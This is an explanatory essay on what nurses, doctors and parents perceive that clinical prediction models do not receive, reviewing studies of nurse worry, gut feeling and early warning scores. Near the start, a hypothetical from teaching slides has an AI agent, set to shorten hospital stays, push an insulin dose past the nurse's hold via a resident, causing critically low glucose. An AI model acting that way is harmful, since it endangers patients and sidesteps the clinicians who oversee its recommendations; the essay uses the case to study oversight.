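# What clinicians notice that AI models are not told, and what it means for human oversight

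## What people at the bedside perceive and what a model is given

Many hospitals use computer models to estimate which patients are getting worse. The model inputs come from the patient's record: vital signs, laboratory results, and sometimes staff notes or images. A nurse, doctor or parent at the bedside can also see that a man who was joking at breakfast has gone quiet, or that his lunch is late, and often nobody records either fact. Private information is whatever a person knows about a case that a given model does not receive, even if someone has written it down. When the person and the model disagree, it matters a good deal whether the person has private information.

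*Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026), a set of slides by a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, uses a hypothetical teaching example in which a patient is due insulin with a meal. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and the dose is meant to offset the rise from food. In the first hour, the patient's glucose is normal and the meal has not arrived, so the nurse holds the insulin. In the second hour, the meal still has not arrived, so the nurse holds the insulin again and gives the patient crackers. Meanwhile, an AI agent, a system that takes steps toward a goal on its own, has been assigned to shorten hospital stays. It escalates a recommendation to the resident, a doctor in training, to give the insulin as the protocol requires. The resident gives it, and the patient's glucose falls critically low. In a companion version without the agent, the meal arrives in the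 third hour, and the nurse rechecks the glucose, finds it drifting out of range, and gives the insulin.

Shorter stays are a crude goal, but even an agent with no other objective would have had reason to wait if its inputs had included the missing tray, because a patient with dangerously low glucose is likely to stay longer. The missing tray is unrecorded context, a fact about the case that is not in the record. The slides leave out the nurse. On most American wards a resident orders insulin and a nurse gives it, and that nurse might well have refused. The example illustrates well what a model can lack, but it can't be used to estimate how often patients would come to harm.

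### How facts get lost on the way to a model

Ward monitors do not pick up the smell of a wound, a gray tinge to the skin or an odd manner. Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, are a clear example of this gap because they have only a microphone. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used them, and 14 described losing information that doctor and patient understood without saying it. Patients pointed to where it hurt, for example. One doctor and a patient discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure without mentioning the patient's metastatic cancer, which both knew about, and the note left it out. Some doctors adapted by speaking for the microphone, such as by naming the left knee aloud, which puzzled the patient. The interviews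 date from late 2024 and the products have changed since, but even a better language model cannot tell from a microphone where a patient is pointing unless someone says so.

Staff also see and say a great deal that nobody writes down. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared films of 135 encounters on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals with the notes. Clinicians classed 1,230 points as major, meaning that leaving them out would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of these correctly, left out 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", and the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% between junior doctors, and their time in the job made no difference. Outpatient notes have similar gaps. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary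 care documentation* compared 49 recorded visits with their notes and found that 31 notes accurately reflected the problems patients had raised. Both studies could count only what somebody said aloud. Their figures exclude anything a nurse noticed but did not mention, so they probably understate how much is missing from the notes.

Blank fields are a separate problem, because a blank can mean several things. In *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, a preprint, Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026) list twelve assumptions that developers should not make, and the first is that missing data equals missed care. Their example is a nurse who does something for patient B one minute before patient A has a code blue, the hospital's call for a life-threatening emergency. The nurse will probably spend the next hour or more in A's room, and nothing in B's record will explain the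 missing entry. Other blanks reflect decisions, as when a nurse holds a blood pressure drug because the morning's readings were unstable, or leaves an intravenous line in place because a procedure is coming up. The held insulin is another such decision, and a model that treats it as a lapse will prompt someone to reverse it. The researchers argue from experience and give no count. They also concede that nurses sometimes simply forget to chart things, and nobody can tell the reason from the blank alone.

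Other facts are recorded but never reach the model, because it uses only part of the record. Most models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use structured data such as vital signs and laboratory values and ignore the typed notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added the notes to one such model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in San Diego. When COMPOSER's risk score fell in an uncertain middle band, a language model searched the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Over six weeks in 2024, with 754 patient visits, the system caught 70.8% of sepsis cases both with and without the notes. But the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, because of facts that staff had already typed into the notes. In an earlier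 test on past cases, a language model working from notes alone caught only 34.4% of sepsis cases, so the notes could not replace the structured data.

The last kind of loss is harder to spot because the fact is still in the data but has lost its meaning. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts and re-analyzes the standard case, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model built to decide who could safely go home would therefore have marked a high-risk group as safe. The project's researchers chose not to use their most accurate models, neural networks, because they could not inspect them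 for similar patterns. In one of the project's datasets, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, which meant "not measured" or "assumed normal". *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* finds more traces of treatment in pneumonia data from 1989. The risk of death jumps at particular levels of a kidney test, though without treatment it would probably climb smoothly. The jumps suggest that doctors treated patients differently on either side of a cutoff.

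Newer records have the same weakness. Rossetti and colleagues point out that a nurse may take one oxygen reading before turning up the oxygen and another after, and both can end up filed within the same hour. Some forms require an answer before the nurse can continue, even when the question does not apply to the patient. An empty field suggests a normal finding at hospitals where nurses chart only abnormal ones, but not at hospitals where nurses must tick a box to confirm that a finding is normal.

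Some of what staff perceive enters the record unintentionally. Staff send routine blood samples in the early morning, so a test at an odd hour often means that somebody was concerned. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour when a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. CONCERN, an early warning system that Rossetti's group developed, relies on similar signs in nurses' charting.

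### Tacit knowledge and the expert nurse

Some of what nurses and doctors notice never reaches the record because they cannot put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was a cyclist's balance. Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to a whole by relying on particulars we do not focus on, which is how we recognize a face and how a doctor recognizes a disease. Textbooks list the symptoms, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. A tacit cue, in this sense, is something a person notices and acts on but cannot fully state, such as a patient "not looking right". People can turn their attention to the particulars and make some of them explicit, but Polanyi held that the analysis always stays incomplete.

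Patricia Benner, an American nursing scholar, made a related argument about hospital wards. Benner's 1982 article *From Novice to Expert*, quoted on the teaching site on-linelearning.ca, describes novices who follow rules without regard to context and experts who grasp a situation intuitively and go straight to the right region of the problem. Benner attributes the difference to experience, defined as practice that refines or overturns what the nurse expected. This gives experts past cases to compare with the present patient. Benner also wrote that experts still need analysis when their first grasp of a case is wrong. The evidence for this account is mostly testimony. *From beginner to expert* (1992), a later study in the same tradition, drew on group interviews in which 105 critical-care nurses told stories from their practice, and on close observation of some of them. These methods are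 a reasonable way to learn what experts believe they notice, but they are poorly suited to measuring how often experts are right. *Benner and expertise in nursing* (1995) criticized the theory as a retreat into tradition and authority, and Gobet and Chassy, who study expert intuition, judge it too simple to account for later research findings.

### More data, or a better reading of the same data

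"The nurse knew" can mean that she perceived something the model did not receive, such as the missing tray, or that she had the same information as the model and interpreted it better. The second is intuition in the sense that matters here. Gobet and Chassy report that definitions of expert intuition emphasize speed, a lack of awareness of one's own reasoning, emotion, a grasp of the whole situation, and solutions of good overall quality. Because such a definition requires good solutions, it excludes hunches that turn out badly, so nobody can use it to show that hunches are reliable.

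Perception is the only advantage clinicians have that a better model cannot remove without new inputs. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, with the same insulin order, the same normal glucose and the same empty dose field. Ninety have food in front of them and a 1% chance of dangerously low glucose if they get the insulin. Ten have no food, and their chance is 40%. Even the best possible model can only give all 100 the average risk, 4.9%, whereas a nurse who glances at the bedside tables can tell the two groups apart. If *X* is the model's inputs, *Z* is what the nurse perceives and *Y* is the outcome, the model can at best estimate P(*Y* | *X*), while the nurse can in principle use P(*Y* | *X*, *Z*). No computation on *X* alone can recover any difference between the two.

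A clinician's advantage over a model is less secure when it comes from reading the chart better. In the San Diego sepsis study, Shashikumar and colleagues tested two ways of using the same notes. When the notes were used only to judge how likely sepsis was, 36.3% of alarms were correct, compared with 58.2% when they were used to compare sepsis with the conditions resembling it. Developers made that improvement without any new access to the patient, and they could presumably also eliminate the advantage of a nurse who only read the chart more sharply.

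Seeing the patient does not always help. A gray face adds little if the blood pressure in the record has already collapsed, because *X* then contains most of the information in *Z*. Clinicians can also see more than the model is given and weigh it badly. Hospitals can change the model's inputs, for instance by scanning meal trays or putting a camera over the bed. Software now recognizes faces, Polanyi's example, from photographs without anyone having listed the features it should use. A model may likewise be able to use a cue that a nurse cannot explain, provided that it receives the image. When a nurse judges that a patient does not look right, she is usually perceiving and interpreting at once, and separating the two takes a study designed for the purpose.

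### Scores, measures and oversight

An early warning score is a number that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration. Simple scores add up points for abnormal vital signs. Others come from machine-learning models that use more of the patient's record. One such model, COMPOSER, when used on its own, raised an alarm at a risk score of 0.6. A high score may lead staff to call a rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who come to the ward to see a patient who may be deteriorating. Many hospitals also accept nurse worry, a nurse's judgment that a patient is or may be deteriorating, as a reason to call. For example, if a ward's rule were to call at 7 points, a nurse worried about a patient with 3 points could still call the team.

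The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a sign multiplies the odds of an outcome, so a ratio of 1 means the sign is uninformative. In the San Diego group, 139 visits involved sepsis and 615 did not, so the odds before any alarm were about 0.23. Among visits with an alarm from structured data alone, 25.1% involved sepsis, which gives odds of 0.34 and a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (0.34 ÷ 0.23). With the notes added, the odds after an alarm were 1.39 and the ratio was about 6.

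AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. When the outcome is uncommon, a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, an earlier test of COMPOSER, the AUROC among emergency patients was 0.945, but only 20.1% of alarms were correct. AUROC also doesn't measure what a score adds to the staff's own judgment, so a model could reach 0.945 by flagging only patients the nurses were already worried about.

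Oversight means that a person can check, stop or correct a model's recommendation. Rossetti would let AI do some administrative tasks alone and parts of others, such as documenting what a clinician has done, but would keep a clinician in the loop wherever AI guides clinical reasoning. In the insulin example, the clinician in the loop was the resident, who had the authority to refuse the dose but, as far as the example shows, did not know about the tray. The nurse knew about it, but the agent sent its recommendation to the resident.

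## Studies of nurses' worry on hospital wards

The nurse in the insulin example could have said that the tray had not come, but nurses' worry is often vaguer. Over the past decade or so, researchers have asked nurses to record their worry during the shift and have then followed the patients. Models already receive the vital signs, so worry gives nurses an advantage over the models only if it predicts something the vital signs do not.

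### What nurses mean by worry

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies from adult wards. In some, nurses explained what had worried them, and in others, researchers examined the recorded reasons for rapid response calls. The reviewers extracted 170 terms, merged the synonyms into 37 signs and sorted those into ten groups. Four groups cover changes in breathing, circulation, temperature and mental state. The others are agitation, pain, a failure to progress as expected, the patient saying they feel unwell, the nurse's impression of how the patient looks or behaves, and knowing that something is wrong without being able to say why. Some of the original terms are very specific, such as "porcelain pale", pressing the buzzer more often, and "a look in the eyes, like a gaze".

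A patient's gaze is a tacit cue that no ward monitor measures. But the list also includes fever, irregular heartbeat and falling oxygen saturation, which most models receive, and low blood sugar, which is a test result. If a patient's breathing rate has risen since yesterday but is still within normal limits, the rise is in the record, but a score that gives points only beyond a threshold does not count it. Most of the studies that mention vital signs describe small changes of this kind. A worried nurse may therefore be noticing changes in the numbers that the score leaves out, and a better model could detect them too.

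The last three groups (patients who said they felt unwell, nurses' impressions and unexplained knowing) appear only in the studies that asked nurses about their work, and in none of the five studies of rapid response calls. Nurses who act on a hunch may record a more respectable reason, or they may wait until they have one. Either way, someone who read only the call records might conclude that nurses never act on hunches.

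In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) examined how 22 articles use the concept of worry. They define it as a nurse's sense of knowing the patient, which the nurse applies by assessing, sensing, recognizing and processing cues. This definition is so broad that it excludes little of what a competent nurse does. Its useful part is the emphasis on knowing the patient, because this gives the nurse a baseline that charts rarely contain, such as how a patient usually talks and what color he usually is. Byrne and colleagues also argue that nurses act on worry early where their colleagues take it seriously, and late where they fear their colleagues' reaction. A study that counts nurses' calls therefore measures their confidence as well as their worry, a problem that largely disappears if nurses fill in a form every shift.

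### Worry next to the vital signs

Douw's group turned its list into such a form, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, which includes nine of the ten groups and omits knowing without a rationale. Nurses on three surgical wards of a Dutch teaching hospital completed it once a shift and whenever they became worried, and they recorded plain worry as a separate item. The researchers linked the forms to routine vital signs and excluded patients who were not candidates for intensive care or for curative treatment. Of 3,522 patients, 102 had an unplanned admission to intensive or high-dependency care or died unexpectedly, which was the outcome studied.

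| Basis of the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain worry | 0.81 |
| The nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early warning score from vital signs | 0.86 |
| Indicators and plain worry | 0.87 |
| Indicators and early warning score | 0.91 |

The nurses' observations alone did no better than the vital signs, and worry alone did somewhat worse. Combining the observations with the vital signs did better than using either alone. The early warning score ranked about 14 in 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, while the combination did so for about 9. Among the ward studies, this is the most direct evidence that nurses notice something a vital-sign score misses.

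This is weaker evidence that nurses notice something the vital signs miss. Three of the nine indicators are breathing, circulation and temperature, and an early warning score only crudely summarizes the vital signs, so some of the gain could come from nurses spotting a trend that the score missed. A second analysis of the same patients partly addresses this. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) looked separately at patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, so nurses had less to find in their charts. Even in this group, nurses had recorded worry and the indicators more often for patients who went on to have an event than for those who did not.

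Adding worry itself to the nine indicators raised the AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.87, so nurses could record nearly everything that made worry predictive by ticking items on a form. This fits poorly with the idea that their expertise can't be put into words. It is also encouraging for anyone who wants to give models this information, although somebody would still have to look at the patient and fill in the form. Other researchers look for signs of concern already in the record, including Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*.

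Nurses also worry about many patients who turn out to be fine. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covers a year on three surgical wards where nurses used the same form. Nurses expressed worry at 605 of the 18,727 measurements with normal vital signs, about 3%. They called the doctor 62 times, and more than half of these calls led to a necessary intervention, which is a good rate for patients with normal vital signs. But nurses made no call for nine worries in ten, and the abstract does not separate passing unease from serious worry that nurses kept to themselves.

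In a smaller Belgian study, *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (2024), Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues had nurses rate nine things they could see or hear, such as a staring gaze, altered skin color and a reduced ability to speak. The nurses' form included no measured vital signs. The researchers compared the ratings with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a widely used British vital-sign score. Within 24 hours, 10 of the 313 patients died, had an emergency resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly. The nurses' scale had flagged nine of the ten, and NEWS, with a threshold of 5 points, had flagged three. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, each extra point on the nurses' scale multiplied the odds of an event by 1.70, and NEWS made no detectable difference.

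Ten events are very few, though. A scale that really detects 60% of cases would detect at least nine out of ten about one time in twenty. The nurses' scale may also have had an advantage in timing, because nurses could fill in the form as soon as they became suspicious, while NEWS was mostly recorded on a schedule. The result agrees with that of the Dutch study, which deserves more weight because it had ten times as many events.

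### The Mayo Clinic's Worry Factor

The best-known figures come from a Mayo Clinic study in Minnesota, *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), which asked nurses for one overall number instead of a list of signs. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units, with 100 beds in total, gave each patient a Worry Factor from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and updated it when they changed their minds. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and the nurse used 2 to 4 for increasing worry that the patient was. The nurses wrote the scores on paper forms that were kept out of the medical record. The researchers collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts and 3,185 patients.

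The researchers tested the scores in two ways. First, they identified 492 suspected deteriorations, counting every score of 3 or 4, and scores of 2 when the nurse had also asked a doctor or other provider to come. Three reviewers who had not treated the patient and did not know the nurse's score then read each case. In 380 cases (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the suspicions of nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those of more experienced nurses. The difference is in the direction Benner's account of expertise predicts, but it is modest.

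The 77% is the share of alarms that were correct. Reviewers read only the cases that nurses had flagged, so a patient who got worse without anyone noticing, and recovered on the ward, would not appear in the study. The reviewers also had the whole record and could often see how the case had turned out, which makes it easier to agree that a patient was deteriorating. But the researchers had told them that some cases were controls, which probably made them more skeptical.

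For the second test, the researchers measured how well the scores predicted transfers to intensive care in the following 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.92 when they grouped the scores into three levels and 0.96 when they used all five. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and a score of 4 alone had a ratio of 40.4. The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives 40.4 as the ratio for scores of 3 or more.

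Even the correct ratios sound more alarming than the absolute risks. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the ordinary risk of transfer to intensive care at 0.15% per patient-day, rising to 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4 and to 5.8% after a 4. So about 97 of every 100 patients with a score of 3 or 4 were not transferred within a day. The paper's counts suggest that the true risks were higher. The paper reports 76 transfers in 31,159 eight-hour shifts, or about 0.7% per patient-day. A likelihood ratio of 17.8 would raise that to about 12%, which means most of these patients would still have stayed on the ward. Their nurses may have been right to worry, since reviewers confirmed most of the suspected deteriorations and staff presumably treated many of these patients on the ward.

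An AUROC above 0.9 is better than most early warning scores achieve. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, gives a usual range of about 0.70 to 0.90 for predicting short-term death. Romero-Brufau and colleagues take the gap as a sign that some of the nurses' accuracy came from recognizing patterns as well as from vital signs. The gap does not show this, because the published scores come from other patients and often from other outcomes, and the Mayo researchers did not calculate an early warning score for their own patients or otherwise adjust for vital signs. The nurses had seen the vital signs and could have reached the same AUROC just by reading them well. In the Dutch cohort, where both measures covered the same patients, worry alone performed worse than the vital-sign score.

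The researchers also had a charge nurse, who supervises the unit for the shift, independently score some of the same patients. The two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses gave a 0 or 1 at the start of almost 98% of shifts, so two people who rarely worried would agree nearly as often by chance.

### When worry helps cause the outcome

Intensive care transfer is a poor test of a nurse's foresight because the nurse influences the decision to transfer. When a Mayo nurse's worry score rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called a provider 98% of the time, and the provider came to the bedside 43% of the time. The chance of a rapid response call in the next 24 hours was 63%. Each of these steps makes a transfer more likely, whether or not the nurse was right to worry.

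Doctors' responses to nurses' worry can make it look more or less predictive than it is. Suppose 1,000 patients are equally ill and nurses worry about 100 of them at random. Doctors go to see those 100 and, to be safe, send 5 of them to intensive care. Only 9 of the other 900 go. Worry then precedes 5 of the 14 transfers (36%) and 95 of the 986 non-transfers (10%), so its likelihood ratio is about 3.7, even though it contains no information about the patients. The ratio can also be too low. If nurses correctly pick out 100 patients who are about to collapse, and early treatment brings their risk down to everyone else's, the likelihood ratio will be 1, as if the nurses had guessed.

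A worried nurse can help to bring about a patient's admission to a higher-care unit whatever the monitor shows, and 97 of the 102 Dutch events were such admissions. The Dutch and Belgian studies adjusted for vital signs to separate what nurses saw from what the monitors recorded, but this adjustment does not solve the problem. The call figures from the surgical wards offer some reassurance, because nurses did not call the doctor about nine in ten of the worries they had while vital signs were normal. Most of these worries therefore had little chance of causing an admission directly.

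The results of a large study from Rome are consistent with this problem. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared triage nurses with five early warning scores over 361,927 emergency department visits. It tested how well the scores and the urgency category nurses assigned on arrival predicted death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, which followed 1.2% of visits. The nurses' AUROC was 0.872 and the best score's was 0.875, a difference that could be due to chance. The other four scores did worse than the nurses. At the cutoffs where the nurses and the best score each caught about 60% of cases, 16.7% of the nurses' alarms were correct, compared with 10.6% of the score's.

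When the two outcomes are taken separately, the nurses predicted admission to intensive care better than all five scores, but predicted death less well than four of them. A patient whom the nurse marks as an emergency sees a doctor sooner and probably has a better chance of an intensive care bed, but the category is much less likely to cause the patient's death.

Bonadia and colleagues raise this explanation and also suggest that triage nurses look for patients whom urgent treatment can help, which excludes some patients who are close to death. The patients' ages fit that second explanation, with a median of 81 among those who died and 68 among those who went to intensive care. The researchers lacked complete data on advance directives, the instructions patients leave about treatment they do not want, so they could not tell how much of the difference each explanation accounts for. The nurses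 had also measured the vital signs before choosing a category, so their judgment and the scores shared much of the same information, and the study cannot isolate what the nurses added by looking at the patient.

### Calls for worry alone

*Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,634 calls to the rapid response team at a private hospital in São Paulo. A nurse's worry was the only reason for 1,263 of them (27%). Of those patients, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% of the patients whose vital signs alone had prompted the call. The team gave drugs about equally often in the two groups (77% and 75%) and ordered laboratory tests more often after worry (55% against 43%).

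The nurses' calls were usually worthwhile. An intensive care specialist came to each one and evidently found something to treat in most of these patients. The specialist's decision is better evidence that the worry was justified than a transfer the nurse could arrange alone, although the specialist knew a nurse was worried and may have been influenced by that.

"Worry alone" could still include abnormal vital signs, because the hospital's limits were wide. A patient could breathe 27 times a minute (the usual rate for an adult at rest is roughly 12 to 20) and have a systolic blood pressure of 92 without crossing any of them. Some of these nurses may have been responding to numbers that any good model would also have flagged.

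The paper's title credits worry with improving outcomes, on the theory that nurses called earlier and so prevented transfers. But patients who have not crossed any limit may be less ill, which would also lead to fewer transfers. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the likelihood of transfer was 57% lower after a worry-only call. However, those factors included the drugs, procedures and tests that followed the call, which partly resulted from the nurse's decision. Gentil and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish cause. To show that the calls prevented transfers, they would have needed a comparison with similar patients whose nurses had worried but not called.

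*Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* gives weaker evidence that worry predicts death. It covers 3,841 patients who moved to intensive care or a step-down unit, one level below it, after a rapid response call. Worry was the only reason for 22.2% of the calls. Staff had cited worry, alone or with other reasons, for 64.8% of the patients who survived and 61.2% of those who died, a difference that could be due to chance. Low oxygen saturation, by contrast, was a reason for 28.0% of the calls for survivors and 44.1% of the calls for those who died. Worry therefore did not predict death among patients already ill enough to move. Predicting death from worry is harder in this group than on an ordinary ward, because the comparison leaves out all the patients whom the team saw but did not move.

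### Designs that avoid the problem

One way to avoid this problem is to use an outcome that staff do not decide, such as death. A nurse's groundless worry will rarely cause a death, and the remaining error mostly makes nurses' worry look less accurate than it is, because the patients they save count as false alarms. The ward studies are too small to use this outcome, with five unexpected deaths in the Dutch cohort and four deaths in the Belgian one.

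Another option is to keep the nurse's judgment from the people who act on it. The Mayo forms stayed out of the record, but the nurses who filled them in were also the ones who called for help, and no hospital could ask a nurse to keep quiet about a patient she thought was dying. A nurse from outside the ward could see the patients and seal her scores, but she would lack the familiarity that Byrne and colleagues consider essential, and she would need permission to reveal the scores in an emergency.

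The third option is to randomize how much the nurse's judgment counts. *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of this with 90,964 patients in Denmark, where hospitals used the ordinary National Early Warning Score (NEWS) for one period and an individual version for another. NEWS runs from 0 to 20, and a protocol uses the total to set how often staff measure vital signs and when they call for help. In the individual version, a nurse who had assessed the patient could subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* (Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2022) reports that the individual version did as well as NEWS on deaths within 30 days and slightly reduced the number of routine measurements. Among surgical patients, however, more died within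 30 days under the individual version.

This trial has the strongest design in the ward literature, and it found no survival benefit from formally including nurses' judgment in the score. That does not prove the judgment is uninformative, because nurses using ordinary NEWS could still telephone a doctor when something bothered them. The trial therefore compared two ways of using nurses' judgment. Nurses could also subtract points, which reduced the observation of a patient, so deaths among those patients could have offset any lives saved by adding points. A version that let nurses only add points would be a cleaner test of worry. The surgical result may be a chance finding in a subgroup, but it is troubling because the Dutch evidence in favor of worry comes entirely from surgical wards.

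### Nurses who work with a score

Hospitals had good reason to introduce scores, because nurses' worry can't make up for measurements that nobody looks at. Langkjaer and colleagues cite a study which found that, before NEWS arrived in eastern Denmark, one in five ward patients developed abnormal vital signs, and nurses were unaware of half of those cases. Patients with abnormal signs were three times as likely to die within 30 days.

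An early warning score also affects how seriously doctors take a nurse's worry. For *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 45 nurses at six Danish hospitals. The nurses valued the scores and said that a high number helped them get a doctor's attention, but a low number made it harder. One surgical nurse described telling a doctor about an unstable patient and being asked for the score. When it was only 2, she said, "it does not sound as dangerous as if the score was 6." Some nurses were afraid of making a mistake by departing from the protocol, even when they were acting on what they had observed. Where they could adjust the score, several added points to tell colleagues that they were more concerned than the original number suggested.

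Nurses elsewhere hold back for similar reasons. *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf* reports interviews about rapid response calls on a general medical unit. Nurses most often described calling because a patient had abnormal objective findings and needed more care than the ward could provide. They were not always sure that other reasons would be considered appropriate. If nurses call mainly when the numbers are already bad, a hospital that evaluates their worry from its call log may conclude that it adds little to what the score had already shown.

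These studies rely on nurses' own accounts, and a focus group on scoring systems invites complaints about those systems. The Danish researchers also watched nurses at work, for 180 hours on 15 wards, and found that they deferred to the scoring systems less than the focus groups suggest. Nurses often measured vital signs more frequently than the protocol required when a patient worried them, and they delayed scheduled measurements when another patient needed help to the toilet. One nurse told the observer that the electronic record "does not really say anything" until she had gone to see the patient.

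Nurses often made that visit to take a blood pressure. While the cuff inflated, the nurse asked how the patient had slept and whether he was in pain. On busy shifts, and routinely on some wards, nurses left the measurements to students or healthcare assistants. The record then still included the measurements and the score, but the nurse had not been in the room when they were taken.

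## Studies of doctors' gut feeling and parents' concern

A family doctor who sees a feverish child usually has less information than a ward nurse. The doctor has no chart of earlier readings. *Research into practice* (Van den Bruel and Thompson, 2014) points out that symptoms and signs are often the only information available. Fewer than 1% of the childhood infections seen in primary care are serious. Meningococcal disease kills about one in ten patients, but it looks like an ordinary viral illness for the first few hours, and doctors miss up to half of cases at the first visit.

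Some doctors report a gut feeling, a sense that something is wrong even though the clinical assessment does not show it. Gut feeling defined this way is narrower than nurses' worry, which may simply be a response to an abnormal blood pressure reading. Not all researchers have kept to this definition, which is one reason their results differ so much.

### The Flemish study

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, tested the feeling in this narrow sense. They analyzed 3,890 children aged up to 16 who had been ill for no more than five days when they saw a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) or a community pediatrician in Flanders, Belgium, in 2004. At the end of each visit, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the history, observation and examination, and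 whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. The researchers counted "unsure" on the second question as a yes. They then searched hospital records and found 21 children who had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a confirmed serious infection, such as pneumonia, meningitis or a kidney infection.

The doctors had a gut feeling about 120 children, including 13 of the 21. But some of those children were plainly ill, so this count does not show that the feeling added anything to an ordinary examination. A better test is among the 3,369 children whose illness the doctor had judged not to be serious, six of whom later went into hospital with a serious infection.

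| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six children with serious infections, a sensitivity of 33%. They had no such feeling about 3,319 of the 3,363 others, a specificity of 98.7%, so the false alarm rate was 1.31%. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, 33.3 ÷ 1.31, or about 25. Without considering gut feeling, the odds of serious infection in this group were 6 to 3,363, or roughly 1 to 560. Multiplied by 25, they become about 1 to 22, a chance of about 4%. When doctors had no gut feeling about a child, the chance was 0.12%.

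A 4% chance of pneumonia or meningitis is ample reason to re-examine a child, and acting on every such feeling would have meant re-examining 46 children, or one in 73. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, a more experienced colleague's opinion, and clear advice to the parents about when to come back. They do not suggest that an inexperienced doctor should send every such child to hospital.

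These results depend on two children, out of six cases, whose doctors had the gut feeling. If one of those doctors had felt nothing, the likelihood ratio would have been about 13, and if one more of the six children had prompted the feeling, about 38. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82.0. Even the lower end would make gut feeling a useful sign, but the estimate of 25 is too imprecise to quote as a fixed value. The published interval for the sensitivity is 4% to 100%. The upper limit can't be right, because the feeling was absent in four of the six cases, and an exact calculation puts it at about 78%.

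Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, so hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have cleared at home. Studies of nurses' worry have the same problem, but it is milder here because the researchers counted a case only if an X-ray, a culture or similar evidence confirmed it. A groundless feeling could therefore lead to more tests but could not by itself create a case.

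### What prompts the feeling

Van den Bruel and colleagues also looked for the features that went with a gut feeling when the doctor had judged the illness not to be serious. The odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high when the parents were concerned that this illness was different from earlier ones. They were 62 times as high when the child had a history of convulsions, but so few children had convulsions that the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to more than 1,000. Reduced consciousness, fast breathing, weight loss, urinary symptoms and not laughing also made the feeling more likely, but temperature made no difference.

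The figure for parents should carry somewhat less weight, because the researchers told the doctors beforehand that an unusually anxious mother might prompt a gut feeling. Still, the parents' concern was informative in its own right. According to Van den Bruel and Thompson, it was 14 times as likely when a child had a serious infection as when the child did not.

Once someone types in a mother's remark that her son has never been like this, an AI model can have that information too. The same is true of most of the other triggers, which the researchers could study only because the doctors had recorded them. But the recorded features accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. The rest could be due to tacit cues, or to differences between doctors that have nothing to do with the child.

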